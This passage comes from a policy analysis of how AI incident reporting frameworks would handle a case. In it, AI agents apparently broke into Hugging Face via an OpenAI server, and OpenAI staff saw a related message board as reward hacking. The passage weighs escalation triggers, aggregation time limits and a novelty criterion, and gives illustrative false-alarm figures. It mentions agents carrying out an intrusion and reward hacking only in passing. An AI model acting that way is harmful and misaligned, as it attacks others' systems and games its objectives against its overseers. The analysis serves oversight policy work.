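By 17 July the same trigger had become more useful. Nobody knew who had developed the agents, so no developer could confirm that it could shut them down. Read literally, the trigger required immediate escalation, three days before the two companies made the link. An international body could have asked the large laboratories to search their test logs for Hugging Face's name. But the trigger seems to assume that the developer is known, so an assessor might have decided that it didn't apply.

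None of the rules would have produced a second report at OpenAI on 17 July, because its staff regarded the break-in as a supplier's problem and so had no event of their own to assess.

### Grouping by a cause that nobody has found

Both aggregation rules would have worked badly between the two companies. On 17 July, an official holding one report about OpenAI's server and another about Hugging Face's break-in could have combined them only by recognising a shared root cause. The evidence for that cause was the server's name and the matching credentials, which the companies did not compare until 20 July. By then they had linked the events themselves, so the rule would have revealed nothing new. Pooling complaints statistically has a similar weakness, since analysts need to know which component the complaints have in common.

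The rules were more promising within OpenAI, because the agents had used the same server each time. DORA's monthly check might have helped most, since a review on 30 June could have compared the May observations with the scanning alert of 27 June, whether or not their combined harm met any threshold.

The shorter limits proposed for AI could have separated the same events. The May observations came 32 days before the scanning alert and 40 days before staff found the compromised server, and the limit for events with a shared technical cause is 30 days. The limit for a shared context is 60 days, so an assessor who classified the agents' behaviour that way could have grouped all the events. The assessor would have had to choose between these limits before anyone understood the cause.

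The opening criterion creates a problem even earlier, because it depends on people recognising that AI was a cause. Hugging Face happened to recognise that AI agents were behind the attack. In the invented week in June, the hospital's IT desk was satisfied that it had a formatting fault. If asked whether AI was a cause, its staff might well have said "no", and the framework would have discarded the event. The framework keeps cases where people are unsure, but that does not help when they are confident and wrong.

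### Whether novelty should be a trigger

Asking whether an event is novel could keep some of these events under review, because officials can recognize that an event is unusual without knowing its cause. Gomez and colleagues considered a novelty criterion but left it out. They wanted the smallest set of criteria that could decide whether to escalate. They chose criteria for their relevance to that decision, precedent in other fields and feasibility when information is limited. Novelty has a clear precedent in the health rules, so the case for leaving it out has to rest on relevance, feasibility or the aim of keeping the set small.

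Unusualness is arguably harder to use as an escalation criterion for AI incidents than for disease outbreaks. Health officials can compare an outbreak with long records of which diseases normally occur in a place and season, but AI developers release new models every few months, and almost any failure of a new model is unusual in some respect. Novelty also does not show that an incident needs an international response, since a strange error may be harmless.

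Suppose, as an invented example, that a laboratory records 1,000 odd events a month, two of which belong to a serious chain. If staff call 20% of the harmless events unusual, a trigger based on novelty alone produces about 200 false alarms. If the trigger also requires a "yes" to a question about serious impact or spread, and staff answer "yes" for 5% of the harmless events, about 10 false alarms remain, assuming the two answers are independent.

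The second question makes the workload manageable, but it also removes real cases. If staff recognise 90% of serious events as unusual but only 60% as likely to spread or cause serious harm, the combined rule catches 54% of them. A laboratory could instead use novelty alone to decide which events stay open, and require a second "yes" only before notifying anyone outside. This would fit the "hold for investigation" status that Gomez and colleagues suggest, though someone would still have to review about 200 open cases a month.

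Events also seem less unusual as they recur. OpenAI's staff probably saw the message board in May as another case of reward hacking, which they knew well, so they might not have called it unusual. When a similar board appeared in July, those who had seen the first had even less reason to be surprised. The health rule partly avoids this problem, because an event that is no longer unusual can still qualify if it is serious and likely to spread. An AI rule would need the same alternative, or staff would gradually stop treating repeated warnings as reasons to escalate.
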